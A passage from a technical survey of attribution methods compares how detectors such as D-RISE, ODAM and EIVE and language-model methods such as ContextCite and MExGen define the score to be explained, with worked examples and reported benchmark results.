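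They argue that gradient methods can't explain missed objects because there is no output to start from. The final list of boxes has no entry for a missed object, but the discarded proposals still have scores and therefore gradients. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) used such gradients to explain partly trained detectors that did not yet return any final detections. It took the gradient of the raw output box that would produce the detection once training was complete.

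### Gradients for one box

A gradient method explains one number from one proposal, either the class score or one of the coordinates, so it doesn't need to search for a matching box.

*ODSmoothGrad* (Gwon and Howell, 2023) computes five maps per detection, one for the class and one for each side of the box. Raw gradients are noisy, so it averages them over 20 copies of the image, each with a little random noise added. The added noise can move the boxes, so the method matches detections between copies if their IoU is at least 0.7.

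Gwon and Howell check the coordinate maps by cutting the true outline of each object into thirds. A map for the left edge should fall mainly in the left third and less in the middle. They report substantial overlap with the expected thirds, though some overlap values are low. This test only measures where the map lies. A more direct test would be to remove the highlighted pixels and check whether the predicted left edge moves more than the right one.

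Coordinate maps also depend on how the detector represents a box. Some detectors predict the distance from a point inside the object to its left edge, while others predict the edge's position in the image. A pixel that pushes the edge outwards increases the distance but decreases the position, so its gradient has opposite signs in the two cases. A method that discards negative values will therefore show what enlarges the box in the first case and what shrinks it in the second.

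*ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell, as HiResCAM did for classifiers, but slightly blurs the gradients first. FCOS, the main detector studied, predicts a box's coordinates as distances to its sides. ODAM discards negative values, so its coordinate maps for FCOS show what enlarges the box. Class maps tended to highlight the middle of an object, while coordinate maps tended to highlight its extent. One explanation took about 2 milliseconds, compared with about three minutes for D-RISE.

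On COCO, ODAM and D-RISE did about equally well in the deletion test (72.7 and 73.4, where lower is better), but ODAM did better in the insertion test (50.3 against 43.4). When 40 people ranked maps from four methods, they put ODAM first in 54% of cases and D-RISE first in 35%.

### Attention maps from detection transformers

A detection transformer has a fixed set of queries, one for each candidate object. Each query collects information from the image through cross-attention, a set of weights over image locations, and then predicts one class and one box. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) turns these weights into a heatmap, so it needs neither gradients nor masks.

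EIVE selects the query with the highest product of class probability and IoU with the target box. It follows this query back through the network's decoder layers, six in the paper's experiments, and makes one attention map per layer. It then averages these maps in two ways, with a weighted arithmetic mean, which keeps areas that are bright in any layer, and with a weighted geometric mean, which keeps only areas that are bright in nearly all layers. The final map is the square root of the product of the two means.

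For Deformable DETR, one of the five detectors they tested on COCO, they report:

| Method | Insertion, class (higher is better) | Insertion, IoU (higher is better) | Deletion, class (lower is better) | Deletion, IoU (lower is better) | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIVE | 0.387 | 0.477 | 0.321 | 0.162 | 0.08 |
| ODAM | 0.273 | 0.287 | 0.332 | 0.181 | 0.23 |
| D-RISE, 2,000 masks | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.320 | 0.164 | 42 |

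EIVE had clearly better insertion results, particularly for box position, but its deletion results were almost equal to D-RISE's. VPS, a slower method that searches for the regions a detection needs, had the lowest deletion scores on this detector. EIVE's compact maps seem to cover enough evidence to restore a detection, but not all the evidence that supports it.

Attention weights also don't show whether a location raises or lowers the class score, only how much it feeds into a query. Earlier layers have already mixed information between locations, so the weight on one location may partly reflect information from others. Since the class and the box come from the same query, EIVE cannot show separately what determined each.

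### Several objects at once

Ecologists who count seals from a drone want to check dozens of detections per image. Zhou, Johnston and Bent (2026), in *Det-LIME*, extend LIME to this case. They hide random patches of the image, run the detector, and look for each original animal $i$ among the new boxes that have the same label and an IoU above a threshold. With $p_j$ as the confidence of new box $j$ and $w_i$ as the animal's share of the total, each animal gets the score

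$$s_i = w_i \max_j \Big[ \min(p_j, 0.95) \cdot (0.7 + 0.3\, \mathrm{IoU}_{ij}) \Big]$$

Det-LIME adds up these scores, counting an animal without a match as zero, and fits one linear model to the total, which gives each patch a coefficient. To draw the map, it multiplies each patch's coefficient by the fraction of the patch inside an animal's box and by a factor that shrinks with distance from the centre of the box.

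Zhou and colleagues compared Det-LIME with three versions of LIME on the same detections. Det-LIME's brightest pixel fell inside the true box for 96% of seals, compared with 52% for the best alternative, and for 99% of penguins, compared with 36%. Much of this gain comes from the drawing step, which pulls the brightest pixels towards the centre of the box regardless of what the detector relied on. For penguins, the share of highlighted pixels inside the box was nearly the same, at 39.8% for Det-LIME and 40.2% for the best alternative.

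The drawing step also gives a value of zero to any patch that touches no box, so ice some distance from a seal can never appear on the map, even if the detector depends on it. And since the coefficients describe the total score, a patch on one seal that helps the detector find its neighbour appears as evidence for the first seal. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run deletion tests or test the components separately, and that they chose the constants 0.95, 0.7 and 0.3 from pilot runs. The maps are still useful for a quick check of many boxes. When the detector labelled black ice as a seal, for instance, the map highlighted the dark, high-contrast texture inside the box.

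### One map or several

D-RISE and EIVE give one map for the whole detection, while ODSmoothGrad and ODAM can give five. A single map is easier to read and shows what most users want to know, which is why the detector reported this object here. But it merges different kinds of influence. If hiding a wheel halves the IoU and hiding a number plate halves the objectness, D-RISE gives both masks a weight of 0.5, and the map can't show that the wheel affects the car's predicted position while the plate affects whether the detector treats it as an object.

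Padmanabhan and colleagues tested class maps and coordinate maps separately on three detectors. None of their four gradient methods was clearly best at explaining both the label and the box on all three. Merging the two maps sometimes helped. On EfficientDet, the merged map explained the label better than the class map did when they used guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network. When they averaged guided backpropagation over noisy copies of the image, the class map alone was better.

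A map that merges different quantities can also depend on their units. Zhao and Chan take the highest of the five values at each location. In an image 640 pixels wide, the gradient of a coordinate measured in pixels is 640 times its gradient when measured as a fraction of the width. Without rescaling, the choice of unit can determine whether the class or the box dominates the merged map. Rescaling each map to its own maximum removes this effect, but then a box edge that depends only weakly on the image looks as important as the class.

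Separate maps are therefore the better default for investigating an error, because a wrong label and a misplaced edge often have different causes. They take little extra compute with gradients, and none with D-RISE if the analyst records the three factors of the best proposal for each mask. Separate maps are also needed for video, where a detector labels an action and marks its start and end. *What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026) designs its baseline and the order in which it restores parts of the input specifically for those boundaries.

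### When the box moves

Suppose that hiding part of the image moves a 100-pixel box 25 pixels sideways and changes nothing else, so that the IoU is 0.6. Published scoring rules disagree widely about how much of the detection is left:

| Scoring rule | Share of the original score that remains |
|---|---|
| Class probability of the same raw box (Padmanabhan and colleagues) | 100% |
| Det-LIME, if its threshold is below 0.6 | 88% |
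| D-RISE | 60% |
| Class probability after matching final boxes at IoU above 0.9 (Padmanabhan and colleagues) | 0% |

Each rule is reasonable for some purpose. A shift of 25 pixels may not matter to a biologist counting seals, but it matters when a car has to steer around an obstacle. A shift of 5 pixels lowers IoU to 0.6 for a 20-pixel box but only to 0.90 for a 100-pixel box, so in D-RISE, position tends to influence the map of a distant pedestrian more than that of a nearby one.

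### When two objects of one class overlap

The maximum in D-RISE causes a more serious error when a similar object is close by. Suppose the user asks about pedestrian A, whose box has an IoU of 0.5 with the box of pedestrian B. One mask hides all of A but leaves B visible. The detector still finds B with an objectness of 0.95, and since the labels agree, the mask gets a weight of 0.5 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.475. Another mask hides B and the legs of A. The detector now finds A with a smaller box, which has an IoU of 0.6 with the original and an objectness of 0.7, so this mask gets a weight of 0.6 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.42. The mask that hides A entirely therefore gets more weight than the one that shows A's upper body, and B's pixels receive credit for the detection of A.

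Det-LIME penalizes position less, which widens the gap. If its threshold is below 0.5 and we use the objectness values as confidence, the two masks score 0.81 and 0.62. D-CLOSE has the same problem as D-RISE because it uses the same similarity and maximum, although Truong and colleagues show some examples of overlapping objects with clearly different maps.

Zhao and Chan's results suggest that this matters in practice. They tested D-RISE on CrowdHuman, a set of crowd scenes that averages 22.6 labelled people per image and labels no other class. With only one class, the class similarity is always 1, so it can't distinguish proposals. The brightest point of the D-RISE map fell on the right person in 1.5% of cases, compared with 95.5% for ODAM. Of the heat that fell on people, 95.3% fell on the wrong ones, compared with 56.9% for ODAM. A uniform map would put about 96% on the wrong people if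 the boxes were equal in size and did not overlap, so the D-RISE maps contained almost no information about which person the detector had found. Mismatched boxes are probably not the only cause, since D-RISE also did badly on small objects in COCO, which has many classes.

ODAM avoids the mismatch because it explains a fixed proposal, but more than half of the heat in its maps still fell on other people. Zhao and Chan retrained the detector to keep the maps of different people apart, which lowered that share to 51.3%. On COCO, the retrained detector's maps did worse in the insertion test, scoring 46.7 instead of 50.3. They see a trade-off, because a map confined to one object implies that the detector doesn't use the surroundings.

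Raising the IoU threshold only partly solves the problem for masking methods. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017), which grouped detections from repeated runs of a randomised detector, found that a threshold of 0.8 often merged different objects in cluttered scenes. A threshold of 0.95 worked better but split single objects into several groups. A masking method with such a strict threshold would count many boxes as lost when they had only moved.

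It is safer to compare each new box with all the original boxes than with the target alone. In the example, the box that survives when A is hidden has an IoU of 1 with B's original box and 0.5 with A's, so it belongs to B, and A should get a weight of zero for that mask. *PTC-IoU* (2026), which estimates the quality of detections in video by comparing each frame's boxes with those of the previous frame, measures how clear such a match is by dividing the difference between the best and second-best IoU by the best. A car whose box has IoUs of 0.8 and 0.2 with two earlier boxes gets 0.75, a clear match, while IoUs of 0.8 and 0.75 give 0.06. An analyst could use the same measure to set aside masked images where the surviving object is unclear, and report how many there were.

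## Which number to explain in generated text

A language model reads its own earlier tokens as input, so someone who asks why it wrote a certain word may want to know about the user's prompt, those earlier tokens, or both. The answer also depends on whether they are asking about that one word or the whole sentence.

### Five choices and three questions

Nguyen argues that an attribution for generated text has no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things, which together form an Attribution Contract: the target score, the piece of text it describes, the inputs eligible for attribution, the inputs to hold fixed, and the generation process. The process must be specified because not every language model generates text from left to right.

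Nguyen's example is the prompt *Translate to French: "The dog is black."*, which a model answers with "Le chien est noir." Integrated Gradients can answer at least three questions about this translation:

| Question | Score | Held fixed | Eligible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What predicts the next token? | Log-probability of "noir" | Nothing | Prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Which prompt tokens matter, given the prefix? | Log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | Prompt |
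| Which prompt tokens matter for the whole span? | Log-probability of "Le chien est noir" | The generated sentence | Prompt |

If the prefix can receive attribution, most of the attribution for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If the analyst holds the prefix fixed, most of it goes to "black". Both maps are correct, but only the second shows which English word the model translated as "noir".

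Nguyen holds the prefix fixed by setting its baseline vectors equal to its real ones, which makes its attribution exactly zero. This also changes the attributions of the prompt tokens, because the method now computes every gradient with the complete prefix in place. Over 120 questions, the prefix received 29% of the attribution when it was eligible. The rankings of prompt tokens with an eligible prefix and with a fixed prefix had a correlation of only 0.63.

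The score for a span is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. For a span from token $i$ to token $j$, with $y_{<t}$ as the prefix at step $t$, it is

$$\log p(y_i,\dots,y_j \mid x, y_{<i}) = \sum_{t=i}^{j} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Explaining a span instead of a single token can reverse a ranking. The table gives invented probabilities for the French words before and after removing one English word from the prompt.

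| Prompt | Le | chien | est | noir | Fall in log-probability of "noir" | Fall in log-probability of the span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Without "dog" | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 4.38 |
| Without "black" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 | 3.00 |

"Black" matters more for "noir", but "dog" matters more for the sentence, mainly because "chien" becomes so unlikely without it.

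The same formula works for outputs of very different lengths. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used it to check whether a model's explanation of its answer depends on the same parts of the prompt as the answer itself. They computed attributions for the answer to a multiple-choice question and for the written explanation, then correlated the two rankings of prompt tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of questions, the average correlation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with Integrated Gradients. The model's apparent consistency therefore depended heavily on the attribution method, even though both methods explained the same score.

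A diffusion language model has no next token to explain, because it starts from a masked or noisy text and fills it in over many steps, in no fixed order. If it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", an analyst can ask which prompt words led to "Paris", or which step determined it. To measure a step's importance, the analyst has to disturb that step and run the rest of the process again, because hiding prompt words can't measure it.

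### Logit, probability or log-probability

Nguyen also tested how much the choice of score matters when everything else stays the same. The test used OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. It answered 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset in up to 16 tokens each. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to the logit, log-probability and probability of each answer token, and compared the resulting rankings of prompt tokens.

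| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The low correlation between log-probability and probability may be surprising, because taking a logarithm never changes which output token is most likely. But attribution depends on gradients, and these differ. If the gradient of the chosen token's logit is $\nabla z_c$, the other two are

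$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k, \qquad \nabla p_c = p_c \, \nabla \log p_c$$

The gradient of a token's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the average logit gradient over the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability. An input that raises all logits equally therefore gets zero attribution. The gradient of the token's probability $p_c$ is the log-probability's gradient multiplied by $p_c$.

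At any single point, that multiplication scales every input's gradient by the same factor and can't change the inputs' ranking. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients from many points, and $p_c$ differs between them, so the ranking can change. Suppose only input A affects the output in the first half of the path, raising the probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, and only input B affects it in the second half, raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.5. For the log-probability, A receives 4.6 and B receives 3.9. The ranking reverses for the probability, where A receives 0.01 and B receives 0.49.

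Part of the disagreement in Nguyen's experiment may come from numerical error. Integrated Gradients did not reliably satisfy completeness on this model, and the same errors could reorder tokens even between two runs with the same score. Rerunning the method on one score with a different number of integration steps would show how large this effect is. The correlations come from short answers by a single model and may be quite different for longer answers or other models, but the gradients of the scores differ in any model that uses a softmax.

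### Why this token rather than that one

A token's log-probability, like a class probability, depends on the logits of all the alternatives, but often the analyst wants to compare the token with only one of them. A contrastive target is the logit of the chosen token minus the logit of that alternative, known as the foil. It is the same margin used in segmentation, with tokens in place of classes.

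Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, illustrate this with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attribution tends to highlight the word just before the prediction, here "from", which makes a verb ending in "-ing" likely. The word "dog" stood out when they explained why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" stood out when the alternative was "walking". Because "from" supports all three verbs, its effect largely cancels out, as the grey texture's does in the margin of "car" over "road".

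Yin and Neubig tested contrastive explanations on pairs of sentences in which one word determines which sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". For both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive explanations generally ranked the deciding word higher than ordinary explanations did, and some ordinary explanations did no better than random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction. This is good evidence that contrastive explanations can isolate a grammatical decision, provided the model relies on the same word a grammarian would.

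The benefit for human readers was smaller. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had given the higher probability. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient explanation and 65.6% with a contrastive one.

Choosing a foil from a whole vocabulary is harder than choosing a rival class in a street scene. Yin and Neubig compared common words with 10,000 foils each and grouped the foils that had similar explanations. For the word "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself". An analyst asking why a model chose a male pronoun could therefore probably use any of these as the foil.

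Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, calculate how much each input token adds to a logit at every layer. The logits are a linear function of the network's final state, so a token's contribution to the contrast between two logits is the difference between its contributions to each. If the subject of a sentence adds 4 to the logit of "has" and 1 to that of "have", it adds 3 to the contrast. Subtraction doesn't work for methods that report only the size of a gradient, because two gradients of equal size may point in different directions. In the same kind of grammar test, their method matched the deciding words better than methods based on gradients or on removing tokens.

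### Tracing a statement to its source text

Many prompts contain documents, and users want to know which passage a statement came from. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passages that support a statement from passages that led the model to write it, and looks for the second kind. If a model misreads a sentence, that sentence caused the resulting statement even if nothing in the source text supports it.

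Like LIME, it removes random parts of the input and fits a linear model to the results. The $d$ parts are usually sentences of the source text, and each run leaves out half of them on average. The target score comes from the probability $p$ of the original statement, given the response up to that point. This is re-scoring, since the model generates nothing new. With $n$ runs, ContextCite chooses the weights that solve

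$$\min_{w,\,b} \; \sum_{m=1}^{n} \left( \log \frac{p(v_m)}{1-p(v_m)} - b - w \cdot v_m \right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

The vector $v_m$ has a 1 for every sentence kept and a 0 for every sentence removed, and the weight $w_i$ is the attribution of sentence $i$. The expression $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$ maps probabilities between 0 and 1 to the whole number line, where a linear model fits more easily. This expression is called a logit, but it describes the whole statement, unlike the raw token scores that are also called logits.

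The last term penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero, so ContextCite can use fewer runs than there are sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. Without the penalty, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the 32 results perfectly. The penalty favours a solution in which few sentences matter, which is usually realistic. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that removing a sentence rarely changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more.

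In tests on question answering and summarisation with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat attention weights, gradient sizes, similarity of meaning and removing one sentence at a time. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. In another test, with instructions hidden in the source text as an attacker might hide them, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential part more than 95% of the time. A successful attack is an easy case, though, because one passage determines the response.

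*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) criticises ContextCite for the amount of computation it needs and its sensitivity to redundant text. Redundancy does cause problems for a linear model. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the score for a statement is 4 if at least one of them is present and 0 if both are missing. The best linear fit, ignoring the penalty, gives each sentence a weight of 2 and has a constant of 1. It predicts 5 with both sentences, 3 with one and 1 with neither, so it is off by 1 in every case. But it still identifies both sentences as relevant, whereas removing one at a time gives each an attribution of zero.

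ContextCite works on whole sentences by default, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried single words, which answers Pramanik and colleagues' further objection that it works only on sentences. In a comparison on mixed paragraphs, HETA placed far more attribution than ContextCite on the passage containing the answer. The size of the difference is hard to interpret. HETA's attributions are never negative and add up to one after rescaling, so its score in this test should not exceed 1, but the reported scores range from 4.25 to 5.10. HETA also explained only the first token of each answer, while ContextCite can score a complete statement.

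### The cost of removing text

Leave-one-out attribution removes one part of the prompt at a time and runs the model once for each part, so scoring every token in a 10,000-token prompt takes 10,000 runs. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds this up by storing the model's intermediate results for the text before each removed part and reusing them, which makes the calculation about 1.6 times faster with almost no change in the result. It also scores large blocks before small ones and can use a smaller model in place of the original. Both save more time but make the attributions less accurate.

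ContextCite needs fewer runs, but still many more than methods that read attention weights. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influence through conversations with AI agents, used 64 runs for each ContextCite explanation and one for each attention-based explanation.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the prompt. The algorithm gives each part of the prompt a weight from 0 (present) to 1 (removed), so that it can remove a part gradually. One backward pass at the complete prompt gives a linear estimate of the effect of any removal. The algorithm corrects this estimate with higher-order terms, which it approximates from random directions in which many weights change at once. It removes a part outright only where the estimate is likely to be poor.

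If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition they call stability, an error of order $\varepsilon$ requires a number of runs proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Halving the error roughly doubles the number of runs, regardless of prompt length. There is also a proof that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor. However, each run takes more computation than ordinary re-scoring because it includes higher-order derivatives.

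The experimental evidence is still limited. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short paragraphs and asked what colour a ceramic coating turns when heated. They kept the model's answer fixed and re-scored it. The higher-order terms shrank in this example, but the algorithm calculated the effect of the paragraph containing the answer by removing it directly, and estimated effects only for the other eleven. The researchers acknowledge that removing each of the twelve paragraphs directly might have been faster. Their method also has the same weakness as leave-one-out attribution on redundant text.

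The meaning of "removed" varies as well. ContextCite deletes the text, which can leave an odd prompt if the parts are single words. *Tokengeist* leaves the text in place but stops the model from attending to it, so that the remaining tokens keep their positions. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token that could have stood in the same place, weighted by how likely the model considers each one there. A prompt token's attribution is then

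$$A = \log \frac{p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with that token unknown})}$$

For "The dog is black", the denominator would average over "white", "big" and all other possible words. This avoids ungrammatical prompts, but computing the average exactly requires the whole vocabulary. This approach can also give an important word a low attribution if the rest of the prompt makes that word easy to guess.

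### Turning a text into a number

Re-scoring needs token probabilities, but many companies that sell access to a model return only text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a scalarizer as any function that turns an output text into a number. One of the two main kinds in its framework, MExGen, is the likelihood scalarizer, which re-scores the original text and averages the log-probabilities of its tokens so that texts of different lengths are easier to compare.

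Similarity scalarizers compare the original text with a new text that the model generates from the altered prompt. One compares a single vector for each text, and another, BERTScore, compares vectors for their individual tokens. A third uses a separate language model to calculate how probable the original text is, given the new one. A fourth uses a model trained to predict whether one text logically implies another.

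To handle long prompts, MExGen scores whole sentences first and then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. Suppose a report has 40 sentences of 20 words each, and the method needs ten runs per part. Scoring all 800 words would take 8,000 runs, while scoring the 40 sentences takes 400. If the analyst then splits the top three sentences into words and keeps the other 37 whole, the 97 parts take another 970 runs, for a total of 1,370. However, the method will never score an important word separately if its sentence has a low overall score.

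MExGen can use several attribution methods. C-LIME is a version of LIME that changes only a few parts at once, so the altered prompts stay closer to the original than ContextCite's, which leave out about half the parts. L-SHAP calculates Shapley values using only neighbouring parts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared these with PartitionSHAP, an existing method that groups tokens into clusters. The table shows how much the score fell as they removed up to 20% of the tokens in order of importance. Higher values are better, but only values in the same row are comparable.

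| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD answers, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

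MExGen clearly did better than PartitionSHAP on DistilBart, the smallest of the three models. The gains were small on the larger models, and leave-one-out attribution did worse than PartitionSHAP on Flan-UL2.

The rankings also depended on the scalarizer, and those from the likelihood scalarizer clearly differed from the others. In removal tests on DistilBart, an explanation usually did best when the test used the scalarizer that had produced it, but explanations from the likelihood scalarizer did well in all the tests. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend the likelihood scalarizer whenever probabilities are available. When they were not, BERTScore came closest to it.

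In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, however, significantly more people thought BERTScore explained the summaries better than likelihood did. This may be because readers can easily see whether the highlighted passages match a summary's meaning but can't see how the model's probabilities change. Their preference is a reason to show users explanations based on BERTScore, but it isn't evidence that those explanations describe the model more accurately.

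### Re-scoring the original or generating a new text

Re-scoring the original text measures how likely the model would still be to write those exact words. Generating a new text shows what it would have written instead. The two methods differ most when the new text is a paraphrase of the original.

Suppose a news report says "The company halted the trial because of side effects" and, further down, "A spokesman confirmed that adverse reactions had led it to stop the study." A model summarises the report as "The trial was halted because of side effects." If an analyst removes the sentence about the company, the model writes "The study was stopped due to adverse reactions." A good similarity score between the original and new summaries might fall only from 1 to 0.95, which makes the removed sentence look nearly irrelevant. But re-scoring the original summary might show its probability falling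 from 0.3 to 0.0003, a drop of 6.9 in log-probability, which makes the same sentence look essential. Both results are correct, because the sentence determined the summary's wording but the model could report the same fact without it.

A small drop in log-probability can also accompany a reversal in meaning. Suppose a model always picks the most likely token and gives "approved" a probability of 0.55 and "rejected" 0.45. If removing a minor sentence from the input swaps these probabilities, the log-probability of "approved" falls by only 0.2, but the new text reports the opposite decision. A similarity score that compares general topic and vocabulary may miss this too, because the two outputs differ by only one word. A scalarizer that checks for logical implication is more suitable here.

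For an audit of one harmful or false sentence, re-scoring is usually the better starting point because it keeps that sentence as the target. Nguyen also recommends it for testing span explanations, since a newly generated text is a different output. Re-scoring takes less computation too, because an ordinary language model can score all the tokens of an existing text in one pass but needs a separate step for each token it generates. The analyst needs newly generated texts to find out whether the reader would still have received the same information. If the model samples its tokens at random, the analyst should also generate several texts from the unaltered prompt to see how much they vary by chance.

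*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses neither procedure to explain a new response. The researchers collect a model's prompts and responses and train a separate network to recognise which ones belong together. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that best match a chosen output sentence. Once trained, it gives an explanation without running the original model. Its selections show only which sentences tend to go together in the model's past responses, and the researchers do not claim that the selected sentences caused the output.

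## Combining many explanations into one

An answer of 200 tokens has 200 log-probabilities, and a segmented car may cover thousands of pixels. An analyst who wants one map for the whole answer or car can add up the scores and explain the total, or explain each score and add up the maps. Both procedures give the same map for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values because these methods, like plain gradients, are linear in the target score.

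The proof takes two lines. Let the total score be $\sum_j w_j f_j$, where $f_j$ is the score of output part $j$ and $w_j$ is a fixed weight. The formulas for both methods appear side by side in Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, and putting the total into each of them gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i\Big(\sum_j w_j f_j\Big) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \sum_j w_j\, g_{ij}(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \sum_j w_j\, \mathrm{IG}_i(f_j)$$

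$$\phi_i\Big(\sum_j w_j v_j\Big) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} c_S \sum_j w_j \big[v_j(S \cup \{i\}) - v_j(S)\big] = \sum_j w_j\, \phi_i(v_j)$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the gradient of part $j$'s score for input $i$, $v_j(S)$ is that score when only the inputs in $S$ are present, and $c_S$ is the weight the Shapley formula gives to the set $S$. The first line holds because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and the second holds because the difference between two sums is the sum of the differences between their terms.

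With this identity, a plain gradient for the 200-token answer takes one backward pass instead of 200. An analyst who has already computed the 200 separate maps can also explain any phrase by adding the maps of its tokens.

The identity holds only if all the maps use the same baseline and hold the same inputs fixed, the total is a sum, and the weights are constant. It therefore applies to a span's log-probability but not to its probability, which is a product of token probabilities. If a token's weight is its own probability, and the analyst lets that probability change with the input, the result also depends on the gradient of the weight.

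Attributions can also be added over inputs to explain a sentence or passage of the source text. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores a fixed response twice, once with the original prompt and once with the tokens of interest replaced by an end-of-text marker. It then divides the difference in log-probability among the replaced tokens, using the change between the two runs at each operation in the network in place of a gradient. The contributions are signed and add up to the measured difference, so a passage's contribution is the sum of its tokens' contributions.

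### Where the identity fails

Adding the explanations of several outputs may not give the explanation of their summed score if the method treats positive and negative values differently. Suppose an input contributes +3 to one output token and −2 to another. Adding first and then setting negative values to zero gives 1, while setting negative values to zero first gives 3. The order therefore matters for Grad-CAM, which sets negative values to zero, and for any method that takes absolute values. A method that never returns negative values can't be linear, because a linear method would have to reverse every sign when the target score is negated.

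This affects HETA, whose attributions are never negative. Pramanik and colleagues define the target for a span as its joint log-probability, but compute the span's attributions by adding up its tokens' scores. The sum measures how strongly each input is connected to the tokens, but it doesn't explain the joint log-probability, because an input that raises one token's probability and lowers another's gets credit for both.

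Rescaling the maps before adding them causes a different problem. Suppose inputs A and B contribute 4 and 1 to one token, and 0.1 and 0.4 to another. The sums are 4.1 for A and 1.4 for B. If the analyst rescales each map to add up to 1, the two inputs tie at 1.0, because the second token counts as much as the first even though the inputs barely affect it.

Optimised masks fail because they come from a search for the smallest part of the input that preserves a score. If output 1 needs either input A or input B, and output 2 needs B, the search may return A for output 1 and B for output 2. The combined masks then contain both inputs, although B alone would preserve both outputs. ContextCite's penalty on large weights has a similar effect, since it can set a small contribution to zero for each token separately but keep it for the whole statement.

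Some systems deliberately combine scores without adding them. *Tokengeist* gives each turn of a conversation the highest score among its spans, so one strongly linked span is enough to give the whole turn a high score. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) uses a voting rule, citing a document for a statement only if the document contributes strongly to at least a set share of the statement's tokens. With a share of 30%, a document that supplied only a two-token number in a 20-token sentence would not be cited.

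### When contributions cancel

Suppose a model summarises a medical report as "The drug is effective but causes nausea." A sentence in the report about side effects at high doses adds 0.6 to the log-probability of "nausea" and subtracts 0.6 from that of "effective". For these two words, the sentence's contributions sum to 0, while the mean of their absolute values is 0.6.

The sum measures whether the sentence made the summary as a whole more likely, which it did not. An auditor who wants to know why the model wrote the summary needs this number. To find out whether the model used the sentence at all, an auditor needs the mean absolute value, which measures how much the sentence affected the individual words. The sentence affected two of them considerably.

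Random errors no longer cancel when attributions are summed as absolute values, so in a long output they can add up to more than a real effect. For example, if an input has no real effect but its attribution at each of 200 tokens is a random error of +0.1 or −0.1, its signed sum will typically be about 1.4 in size, but its absolute sum will be 20. An input with a real effect of 3 on one token and none on the others would rank above the first input by signed sum and far below it by absolute sum.

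It is therefore worth reporting both sums, or the first divided by the second. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, call this ratio direction consistency and compute it over the tokens of an input passage:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\left|\sum_n a_n\right|}{\sum_n |a_n|}$$

The ratio is 1 when all the attributions $a_n$ have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. It can also be computed across output parts, and for the sentence about side effects it is 0.

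### How much each part should count

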